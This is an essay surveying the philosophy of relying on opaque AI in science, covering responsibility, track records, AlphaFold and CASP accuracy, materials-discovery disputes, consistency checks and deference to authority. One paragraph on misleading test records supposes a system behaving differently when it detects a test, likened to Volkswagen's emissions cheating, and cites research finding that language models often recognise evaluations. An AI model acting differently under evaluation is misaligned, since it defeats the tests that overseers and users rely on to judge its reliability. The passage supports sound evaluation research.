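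Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and a machine could count as a single extended agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard would allow this if the scientist could notice when something went wrong. But a scientist who would notice a classifier calling a seagull a toaster might well miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark requires no monitoring, since people do not monitor their own memories either. However, he counts a tool as part of someone's mind only if the person accepts its output more or less automatically, and scientists do not treat opaque AI that way.

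A case where nobody can test the machine's answer makes the replies to Koskinen easier to judge. Suppose a government plans to bury nuclear waste in metal canisters that must stay sealed for 100,000 years. It consults a machine with an excellent record in chemistry, whose answer is that one design will last, with no supporting argument. No canisters that old exist to check the answer against. Engineers can watch samples corrode for a few decades, and archaeologists have metal objects several thousand years old, but neither covers more than a small part of the period. Koskinen's worry applies here because no one can vouch for the answer, and if training made the machine somewhat too likely to call a design safe, no one chose that bias.

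### What taking responsibility involves

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of the responsible person. He says that "taking responsibility" for a system might require either fully understanding how it works internally or being able to design, monitor and control it so that its processing follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks that Koskinen's argument needs the first, but that trust among scientists needs only the second.

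To show that the first is too strong, he asks readers to imagine that they have a three-year-old son. The boy's brain is more complex than any existing AI, and his parents often don't know why he acts as he does, yet they are commonly liable if he damages something. The example shows that people can owe compensation for the behaviour of something they do not understand, but not that they can vouch for it. Parents who pay for a window their son broke can't guarantee his account of who else was in the garden, and a scientist who uses an instrument needs something closer to that guarantee.

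His other example is more effective. Koskinen accepts that researchers do not fully understand how their own minds work. If taking responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could take responsibility for their own conclusions, which is absurd.

Koskinen had anticipated something like this. She agrees that much of a researcher's thinking is opaque, but says scientists do not accept the opaque part as a justification. A chemist may not know how a hypothesis came to her, but she still has to publish evidence for it that others can examine. When a claim comes from a neural network, there may be no separate evidence to publish. Peters answers that the reasons researchers give are often after-the-fact rationalisations, and that programs for explaining a network's outputs can supply them too.

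Koskinen has the stronger argument. The chemist's published reasons can be good evidence even if they played no part in forming her belief, because readers test those reasons against the facts. Programs that explain a network's output typically report which inputs influenced it, which is information about the network. Peters's comparison works better for machines that write out an argument, as language models now do. Readers can assess that argument as they would the chemist's reasons, whatever went on inside the machine.

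Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let companies disclaim responsibility for the opaque systems they build and sell, because under it only someone who fully understands a system can take responsibility for it. He would rather developers publish their design choices, explain what they did to avoid errors and submit to independent audits. He grants that existing checks on AI developers may be weaker than those on scientists.

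In the canister case, the developers can choose the training data carefully, monitor the machine and correct the faults they find. But Peters's second meaning also requires the system to be reliable, and they cannot show that it is reliable about the next 100,000 years. So although they can take responsibility for how they built the machine, they cannot vouch for the claims it produced for the government.

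### Trusting the people who ran the tests

Jakob Ortmann, in *Of Opaque Oracles*, drops the requirement that anyone understand the machine. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions did very well when outside assessors compared them with laboratory results, though no one can say everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that scientists may rely on it anyway if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and the tests have compellingly established that it is reliable for the kind of question at hand.

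This keeps much of Koskinen's account. Scientists still have to trust people, because a dishonest tester could choose easy questions or leave out failures. But while Koskinen wants those people to know how the instrument works, Ortmann will accept people who know how well it works. Medicine has often accepted the second kind of knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain.

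Koskinen might object that a test score does not reveal the value judgements built into a system. A tumour classifier that misses few cancers but raises many false alarms reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, and its developers may not have made that judgement deliberately. Testers can partly address this by reporting the two kinds of error separately, so that a hospital can decide whether the balance suits its patients. But they can report only the kinds of error they thought to look for.

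Ortmann's position implies that the government isn't entitled to rely on the machine's answer about the canisters. No test has established that the machine is reliable about such long periods, however good its record on other chemical questions. That seems right, but the waste still has to go somewhere, and the government may have no better source.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, doubts that good test results are enough even for more ordinary questions. Developers usually test a network on examples held back from its training and drawn at random from the same collection. Two networks can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in use. For example, one might have learned to recognise tumours and the other the scanner in the ward where the sickest patients go. Both would do well until the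 hospital replaced that scanner, and then the second would fail. Rare cases add to the problem, because in many fields unusual events are common enough to matter but too varied for any test to cover.

Duede asks whether scientists could justify relying on such networks the way they justify relying on instruments. People used many instruments successfully before they understood them. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists defined pH. Duede thinks this was reasonable because a physical process connected the thing measured to the reading. Once users had found the conditions under which litmus worked, they could count on it to keep reacting the same way.

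Litmus paper reacts physically to the acid it detects. A computer simulation has no such connection to its subject, but the people who write it know which equations it solves and when their method of solving them applies. A trained network also lacks the physical connection, and nobody knows what general rules it has learned or where they stop working.

In Duede's view, reliance on experts isn't a model for relying on neural networks either. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and referees approved the proof. These are good reasons only because someone has followed the proof, which is Hardwig's point about chains of authority. Even if a network has reasons of some kind, no one can evaluate them. Researchers can change an input slightly and see how the output changes, but nobody assesses an expert's argument by estimating how the expert would have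 answered a slightly different question.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more optimistic, arguing that people's relation to some opaque AI may be similar enough to a layperson's relation to an expert to serve as a blueprint for using that AI ethically. The comparison seems fair from the layperson's side, since a patient can't follow how either the radiologist or the software reaches a conclusion. But other radiologists can follow the radiologist's reasoning, and laypeople rely on that even if they never think about it.

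Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but that the justification is of a new kind, which researchers are still working out by experimenting on the networks themselves. This fits Ortmann's position better than it first appears to. Ortmann requires a system to be tested for the particular context in which people will use it, and a network that has passed only on scans from one machine has not met that requirement for scans from another. Duede's examples mainly show how hard it is to tell where a context ends.

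### Finding ideas and justifying claims

In a second paper, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede describes a way of using opaque systems that avoids most of these difficulties. Scientists can treat a network's output as a hint about where to look and then justify what they find by other means.

One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry and also by its algebra, and they suspected that the two were connected without knowing how. A team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, so there was probably a connection to find. The team then worked out which geometric quantities the predictions depended on most, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these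 to define a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a formula. They found counterexamples, repaired the conjecture and proved that there is a constant *c* such that every hyperbolic knot *K* satisfies

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, vol measures the size of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space is. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would still be true if all of the network's predictions had been flukes.

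Duede's other case is predicting where aftershocks will strike, which geophysicists do poorly. A forecast's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen place that had an aftershock above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The geophysicists' best theory scored 0.583, while a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three quantities the theory had left out accounted for nearly all of the variation in those forecasts. They could then improve the theory and test it in the usual ways.

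Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in 2019 that a statistical formula with two adjustable parameters did as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. Their result supports another of Peters's points against Koskinen, that scientists can often replace an opaque model with a transparent one without losing accuracy. It also suggests that the network's success was a less specific guide to the physics than it had seemed. This did no lasting harm, because the physical claims never depended on the network for support.

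Koskinen agrees with Duede about such cases. She says in a note that she worries about scientists using opaque systems to justify claims, and that using them to come up with hypotheses is unproblematic.

The government might also be able to use its machine this way, by asking what would make the canisters fail rather than whether they will last. If the answer was that the main danger was sulphide in the groundwater, and that a thick layer of clay would keep it away from the metal, chemists could measure the sulphide and test how fast it moves through clay. They would still have to extrapolate a long way, but critics could examine the claims behind the design one by one. Schliesser argues similarly that, in research generally, an answer is fragile if it comes without steps that people can survey, so someone very skilled has to check it.

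### Responsibility spread across institutions

More recent contributions look beyond the machine and its developers to the wider community of scientists. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
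- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

She gives up the third. Following Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as belonging to the community, she argues that the principles AlphaFold uses can count as knowledge even though no individual understands them, as long as they play the right role in collective scientific work. Song (2026) holds a related view, that reliability comes from how AI models and their predictions are connected to scientific communities and other scientific products.

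These accounts describe protein science well. A biologist who designs an experiment around a wrong structure will often get results that make no sense, so heavy use tends to expose mistakes. The canister prediction could become just as well integrated if engineers designed a repository around it, regulators wrote it into their standards and other countries copied the design, but none of them would learn anything about whether it was true. Integration into science supports a claim only when some of the people using it would notice if it were false.

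Bruynseels and colleagues are more concerned with who takes the blame. They recommend that people reserve trust for human beings and their organisations and speak only of relying on AI models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. That is hard to do for a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses, because it depends both on the developers' choice of data and training methods and on thousands of earlier scientists who produced the data and trusted their own colleagues. Still, a company can make commitments in Hawley's sense. It can promise to test its model properly and publish the failures, and it betrays its users if it hides them. It could also promise that the canisters will last, but this would be worth little, since the company will almost certainly be gone long before anyone could hold it to that promise.

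The remaining dispute is mostly about questions some way outside the tests. Where honest people have run good tests that cover the question, Ortmann has answered Koskinen adequately, and reliability is enough provided someone answers for the tests. But engineers who understand a bridge can work out what an unusual load would do to it, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it had never collapsed. Koskinen is right that something is missing when nobody has that kind of understanding. The loss matters little for a protein much like the ones in the tests, but a great deal for the canisters.

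### What journals require of authors

Scientific journals had to decide whether a machine could be responsible for a paper when researchers began to list ChatGPT as a co-author. Most of the policy came from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers in all fields, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Both decided in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. COPE added that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

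The responsibility therefore falls on the human authors. They must disclose how they used AI, and COPE holds them fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part a machine produced. ICMJE tells them to review machine-produced material carefully, since it can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. Under ICMJE's four conditions for authorship, a person must contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

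These rules are closer to Peters's second meaning of responsibility than to his first. They do not require authors to understand how a machine works, just as they do not require a biologist to understand the electronics in a sequencer. Authors who only partly understand a machine-made proof they submit can still release it in a form that others can check with a proof assistant, which removes much of the doubt about its steps.

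It is harder to see how anyone could keep the promise for a claim like the one about the canisters. In the Surgisphere case, the authors retracted because they could not obtain records that should have existed. Here the authors could hand over everything, including their question, the machine's full output and all its test results, and a reader who doubted the claim would be no closer to knowing whether it was true. Careful authors would report only that a particular system gave this answer and had passed certain tests, none of which covered more than a few decades. They could take full responsibility for that report, but nobody would be answering for the claim that the canisters will last 100,000 years.

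## How far can tests and track records replace checking?

People who cannot check a machine's answer can still test the machine on questions whose answers they know. If it does well on those, they may reasonably expect it to be right about the rest. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) built a theory of justification on this expectation and called it computational reliabilism.

According to Durán and Formanek, someone can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation without following its steps, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted the idea from Goldman's more general theory, process reliabilism. Goldman's example of a reliable process was a good espresso machine. If it made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

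On Goldman's view, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no idea whether the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more. Scientists who rely on a simulation should have reasons to think it reliable, and reasons to trust the tests that showed this. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

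- Verification and validation: verification asks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness: researchers build several models on different assumptions and see whether they agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that modelled individual people and another that modelled whole populations and the travel between them.
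- A history of success and failure with the methods the simulation uses.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Verifiers have less to check a neural network against, because nobody wrote down the rules it is supposed to follow. When Durán extended the theory to machine learning, he counted technical performance as only one of three kinds of evidence, along with how well a system fits established science and whether scientific communities accept it after debate and replication.

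Durán illustrates the need for all three with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to pick out criminals from ID photographs. It scored 0.954, where guessing would score 0.5. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, so facial features alone cannot justify calling someone a criminal. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested a simpler problem. The non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, and if the network had learned to detect smiles, testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not have revealed this.

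Fit with science and acceptance by scientists are hard to quantify. Comparison with known answers gives an error rate, which people need when deciding whether to act on an answer they cannot check.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers draw *n* questions at random from the kind that people will ask, and the machine answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

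(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

(The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.) Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 clean cases the bound is about 1%, and a single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. The drug company in the earlier example needed to know whether the error rate was below one in thirty, and 90 clean cases would be enough to show that at this level of confidence.

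Suppose the machine gives 700 more answers that nobody can check, roughly the number of mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026. The true error rate may be far below 1%, but 300 tests are too few to show that. At 1%, about seven of the 700 answers would be wrong, and nobody would know which. The chance that all 700 were right would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

How much a 1% error rate matters depends on how people use the answers. A laboratory screening 700 candidate drugs can tolerate seven false leads, since later tests will eliminate them. A researcher whose argument needs ten of the answers to be true faces a nearly 10% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Confidence that all 700 answers are correct would require far more testing. To bring the expected number of errors down to 0.05, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 14,000,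 and establishing that would take about 42,000 test cases without an error.

### How a clean record can mislead

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people later ask. When a machine outperforms experts, the test questions are often easier, because testers need questions whose answers someone can find out. If only 15 of the 300 test questions were as hard as the later ones, the bound for the later ones is 3/15, or 20%.

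Selective reporting can also make a record look better than it is. A system that is wrong 4% of the time has only a 1.7% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. But if its developer tries 20 different sets of 100 questions, the chance that at least one set has no errors is about 29%. A developer who published only that set would seem to have shown that the error rate is below 3%.

Errors may also come in clusters. If the 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, each so similar that the machine gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the testers have only 30 independent cases and the bound is 10%. Clustering can also make errors more harmful, because seven mistakes about the same disease could mislead everyone who studies it, while seven scattered over 700 problems may be only a nuisance.

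Finally, a system may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while the test ran. Language models can often recognise tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model scored 0.83 at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

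### AlphaFold and the blind contest

Structural biologists had a way to avoid some of these problems long before AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters are about to determine or have not yet made public, and send the amino-acid sequences to the competing teams, who typically have three weeks to predict the shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

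The teams cannot practise on the answers, which are not public, and they cannot hide their failures because the organisers publish every prediction. But the proteins are not a random sample, since experimenters choose ones that interest them and that they have some hope of solving.

Ortmann relied on the results of the 2020 contest when he argued that scientists may use AlphaFold2 without understanding it. The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one, work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions, and average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 ångströms apart.) A prediction with 75% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all of them within 4 would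 score 92.5.

AlphaFold2's median score in CASP, a test of protein structure prediction, was 92.4. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that about two-thirds of the 96 targets (proteins or parts of proteins) received a prediction scoring above 90, which they consider competitive with experiment. Another team beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets. On the hardest targets, which had no detectable similarity to any known structure, the best predictions averaged about 85, up from a little over 60 two years earlier.

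Three targets had much lower scores than the rest, but poor prediction was not clearly the cause for any of them. Experimenters had determined two of the structures by nuclear magnetic resonance, which often gives a less exact picture than X-rays. One of these proteins is flexible, and the best predictions may show one of the shapes it takes. For the other, the best predictions fitted part of the experimental data better than the experimenters' own structure did. The third target was part of a bacterial flagellum, and its shape depends on neighbouring parts that the organisers had not described to the teams. Once a machine is about as accurate as the reference answers, a mismatch between them no longer shows which is wrong.

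Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly in the contest's 2022 round. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, for every target in the 2024 round, at least one competitor got the overall fold right, though competitors still had trouble with irregular structures and with chains that change shape when they bind to other chains. CASP thinks the 2024 results suggest a plateau in some areas. Teams finished their predictions for the next round on 11 September 2026, and CASP (2026) scheduled the results for 29 November.

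### Confidence scores and their errors

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score between 0 and 100. The network learned during training to estimate how well each part of its prediction would match an experimental structure. The score covers only local accuracy, as *Fold or flop* points out. Two halves of a protein can both have high scores and still be in the wrong position relative to each other.

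Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested AlphaFold2 against proteins whose structures experimenters had recently determined with X-rays. X-ray data yield a map of where a protein's electrons are, and biologists fit a structure to the map. Terwilliger and colleagues calculated their maps without using the published structures, so that they could tell a mistake by AlphaFold from a mistake in the published structure. They also measured how far each amino acid in a prediction was from its published position:

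| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The last row compares pairs of experiments and shows how much disagreement to expect when nobody has made a mistake. Even the most confident predictions were off by more than 2 ångströms twice as often as pairs of experiments differed by that much. An error of that size may not matter when comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at 733 amino acids that the experimenters had highlighted in their papers, usually because they affect what the protein does. AlphaFold's predictions clearly conflicted with the data for 7% of them, the same share as for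 amino acids in general.

Confidence scores help with the problem of unfamiliar questions. In the proteins that Terwilliger and colleagues studied, 86% of amino acids scored above 90, but across all human proteins only 36% do. If the error rates in the table held for human proteins, the share of amino acids more than 2 ångströms out of place would rise from about 13% to roughly 40%. This estimate is rough because many low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape to predict. A biologist could not foresee this rise from the overall error rate alone, but can use the scores to see which parts of a prediction are doubtful.

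The scores are less helpful where AlphaFold is weak. Disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, make up 30 to 40% of human proteins. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* cites a finding that the 2024 version wrongly gave 22% of disordered amino acids an ordered structure. AlphaFold2 also could not account for the chemical changes that cells make to proteins after building them, or for other molecules that bind to a protein and change its shape.

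Biologists have adopted the predictions anyway. The public AlphaFold database holds over 200 million of them, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that more than 3 million researchers have used it. In March 2026 the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which runs the database with DeepMind, began adding predicted protein complexes. The partnership had calculated about 30 million, but according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, only 1.7 million went into the main database at first, all high-confidence predictions for pairs of identical proteins. EMBL planned to offer another 18 million less certain predictions separately.

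Many experimenters use a prediction as a starting point for their own measurements. When X-rays scatter from a crystal, a detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which experimenters need to reconstruct the structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how they can estimate the missing phases from a predicted shape, if it is close enough to the real one, and then determine the structure. If the prediction is badly wrong, the calculation will usually fail.

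Drug researchers often skip checking a predicted structure. They may use it to design molecules that might bind to it, then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. A wrong structure would tend to produce molecules that do not work, but molecules also fail for many other reasons, so a failed drug candidate is poor evidence against the structure.

### Disputed claims of new materials

The search for new materials shows what can happen without a contest like CASP. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a neural network called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and that it expected about 380,000 of them to be stable enough to try making. As evidence, the company cited 736 structures that other laboratories had made independently. That list cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains only successes and nobody had recorded how many of the other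 structures chemists had tried and failed to make.

On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the products from their X-ray patterns. The team said the A-Lab had attempted 58 new materials in 17 days and made 41 of them.

Both claims met strong objections in 2024. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that none was a new material. They blamed unreliable automated analysis of the X-ray patterns. They also thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had assumed that each element has its own places in the crystal, but in the known compounds different elements share places at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, agreed that a person could have analysed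 the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Their criticism is mostly about novelty and usefulness, and it does not show that most of the structures are unstable.

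In CASP, experimenters determine each protein's structure without relying on anyone's prediction. The A-Lab's software looked for the predicted structures in the X-ray patterns, so its analysis relied on the same assumption as the predictions, that every element has its own place in the structure. A check that relies on the same mistaken assumption as a prediction has almost no chance of catching the mistake, however many samples the robots make.

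### Tests that need no reference answer

Some tests work even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. Software testers use them for programs that Weyuker would have called non-testable. They check whether several outputs stand in the right relation to each other. For example, sin(180° − *x*) = sin *x* for every angle, so if a program gives different values for 20° and 160°, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the sine of either.

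Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A program that returns sin² *x* by mistake will pass the test above but fail a second one, that sin(−*x*) = −sin *x*. A program that always returns zero will pass both but fail a third, that sin² *x* + sin²(90° − *x*) = 1. A program that returns sin 3*x* will pass all three, although it gives the sine of 30° as 1 instead of 0.5.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to machines whose individual answers people cannot check. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the two players swap positions, so that White has Black's pieces and Black has White's, the player to move should have the same chances. Rotating the board should also make no difference when there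 are no pawns and castling is impossible.

Leela was nearly always consistent when players swapped positions, with ratings differing by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. It did worse on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In those 0.09%, about 180 positions, at least one rating must have been off by more than 0.25. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures when they searched for them with a program. Giving Leela eight times as much search for each position reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven.

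A clean record puts an upper bound on the error rate, while consistency failures put a lower bound on it. If two answers to the same question differ by some amount, at least one of them is wrong by half that amount or more. Consistency tests can also be used on questions that no track record covers. Suppose a machine gives a nuclear-waste canister a 90% chance of lasting 100,000 years and an 80% chance of lasting 50,000. We can tell without waiting that at least one estimate is wrong, because any canister that lasts 100,000 years also lasts 50,000.

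Fluri and colleagues ran similar tests on forecasts by GPT-4, a language model now long out of date. They asked for the probability that something would happen and the probability that it would not. In 11% of cases, the sum of the two differed from 1 by more than 0.2. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 3%. But the model then became slightly less consistent when they reworded a question, so improving a machine's result on one test may not make it more consistent in general. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) later found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore be useful evidence of accuracy, though a perfectly consistent machine can still be wrong.

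Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick tested AlphaFold 3 this way in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (June 2026). They replaced some of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones they expected to disrupt the shape. A system that had learned how proteins fold should then predict a different shape, or at least become much less confident. But even with 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was still just above the usual threshold for a high-confidence prediction.

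This is less decisive than the tests on Leela, because real proteins can tolerate many changes and nobody made most of the altered proteins to see what shape they would take. Stronger evidence comes from 15 further proteins that experiments had shown to switch shape when particular amino acids change. When Feldman and colleagues altered those amino acids, the predictions barely changed. Other researchers have had more success. *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues* cites work in which AlphaFold2 correctly predicted the local effects of single changes, and well-chosen changes led it to predict both shapes of a few switching proteins.

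### Are reliable predictions scientific knowledge?

Whether AlphaFold has learned how proteins fold matters to Zakharova's trilemma. She resolved the trilemma by accepting that scientific knowledge can be hidden from all humans. A computational reliabilist might instead reject her claim that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they follow from established principles, and say that a reliable enough prediction is knowledge, whatever it follows from.

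In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova uses a lottery to argue against this. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has excellent reasons to expect to lose, but does not *know* that the ticket will lose. Similarly, she argues, knowing how often AlphaFold is right is not the same as knowing that it is right about a particular protein. She also imagines a guru with a good record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If a good record were enough for scientific knowledge, she thinks, the guru should receive the prize.

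The lottery is a good comparison for the 700 unchecked answers, because the reasons for believing the seven wrong ones would be the same as for the other 693. The comparison fits AlphaFold less well, since each prediction depends on the protein's own sequence and has its own confidence scores.

Zakharova also doubts that computational reliabilism can cover AlphaFold at all, because when AlphaFold predicts a structure that nobody has measured, there is no measurement or theory of folding to check the prediction against. This objection seems too strong, since CASP entrants also had to predict structures without seeing the answers, and their results are good evidence about similar proteins. The objection is stronger for proteins unlike any that experimenters have studied.

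Her own solution works only if the network has learned principles of folding. A good test score alone cannot establish this, because a system could also do well by matching new proteins to shapes it had memorized. Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold does a lot of this matching. The 2020 contest is evidence against their view, since AlphaFold2 did nearly as well on proteins with no detectable similarity to known structures. A biologist deciding whether to confirm a structure before building an expensive project on it does not need to know who is right, because that decision depends on how often AlphaFold is wrong about similar proteins.

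## Should an expert defer to a machine that outperforms experts?

An expert often has an opinion before consulting a machine. A radiologist may see no cancer on a scan, then learn that a program with a better record than hers has flagged cancer. She can adopt the program's answer and set her own reading aside, or weigh the two. Philosophers were already debating this choice about human authorities.

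### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski defended the first option in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. In her view, an authority's belief gives other people a reason that replaces their own reasons on the question instead of adding to them. She calls this preemption, and she adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. People still have the replaced reasons but don't use them to decide. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither fact affects her decision.

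The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Jennifer Lackey quotes Raz's version in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a person makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight. She will be wrong as often as the authority in cases where she sides with it, and as often as before in cases where she still contradicts it. So if she has no other relevant information, she can match the authority's record only by following it every time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. People asked to predict the next flash tend to choose green 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

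The rival position is the total evidence view, on which an authority's word is a strong reason that people should weigh alongside everything else they know. Lackey defends a version in which experts are advisers. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, since they hear experts from both sides and must still reach their own verdict.

Lackey replies that Raz's argument does not require people to set their own reasons aside. People who keep those reasons but give the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them all will reach the same answers as people who set them aside. They could do even better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong.

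Lackey also objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject absurd advice. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient will trust their own belief about the pills more than their belief that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor will lose that status. Lackey answers that comparing the two beliefs is just weighing evidence. And some people won't make the comparison, because they grew up in a group whose leaders shaped all their other beliefs. Even people who eventually reject an authority may have gathered no evidence of their own in the meantime.

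Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), thinks preemption does especially badly in a different case, when the person and the authority already agree. Someone with a good reason for a belief would have to stop relying on that reason as soon as an authority confirmed the belief.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower form of preemption, in which an expert's judgement replaces only the reasons that belong to the expert's field. Suppose five friends share a bill of €242, and the one who is best at arithmetic says each owes €450. The others can reject this without redoing the sum, because nobody's share can exceed the total. But Grundmann warns against rejecting a claim just because it sounds absurd. A rope that fits tightly around the equator could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round if it were 12 metres longer,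 though most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

Grundmann's defence works best for laypeople, because he assumes that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence a layperson has. A radiologist cannot assume this about a program. She may know where the patient feels pain, or that an old operation left a scar, while the program may have received only the image.

### Can a machine be an authority?

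Some philosophers doubt that the concept of authority applies to machines, because definitions often require an authority to hold beliefs or offer testimony. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Rico Hauswald would revise the concept so that AI systems can count as authorities too. Hauswald points out that people already defer to some sources that have no beliefs. Bell would rather keep the old concept and treat an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier when that helps answer a particular question.

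Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. But they think a person who successfully makes such a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a similar criticism by Boisseau. They reply that people who compare AI with experts need only claim that it can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert.

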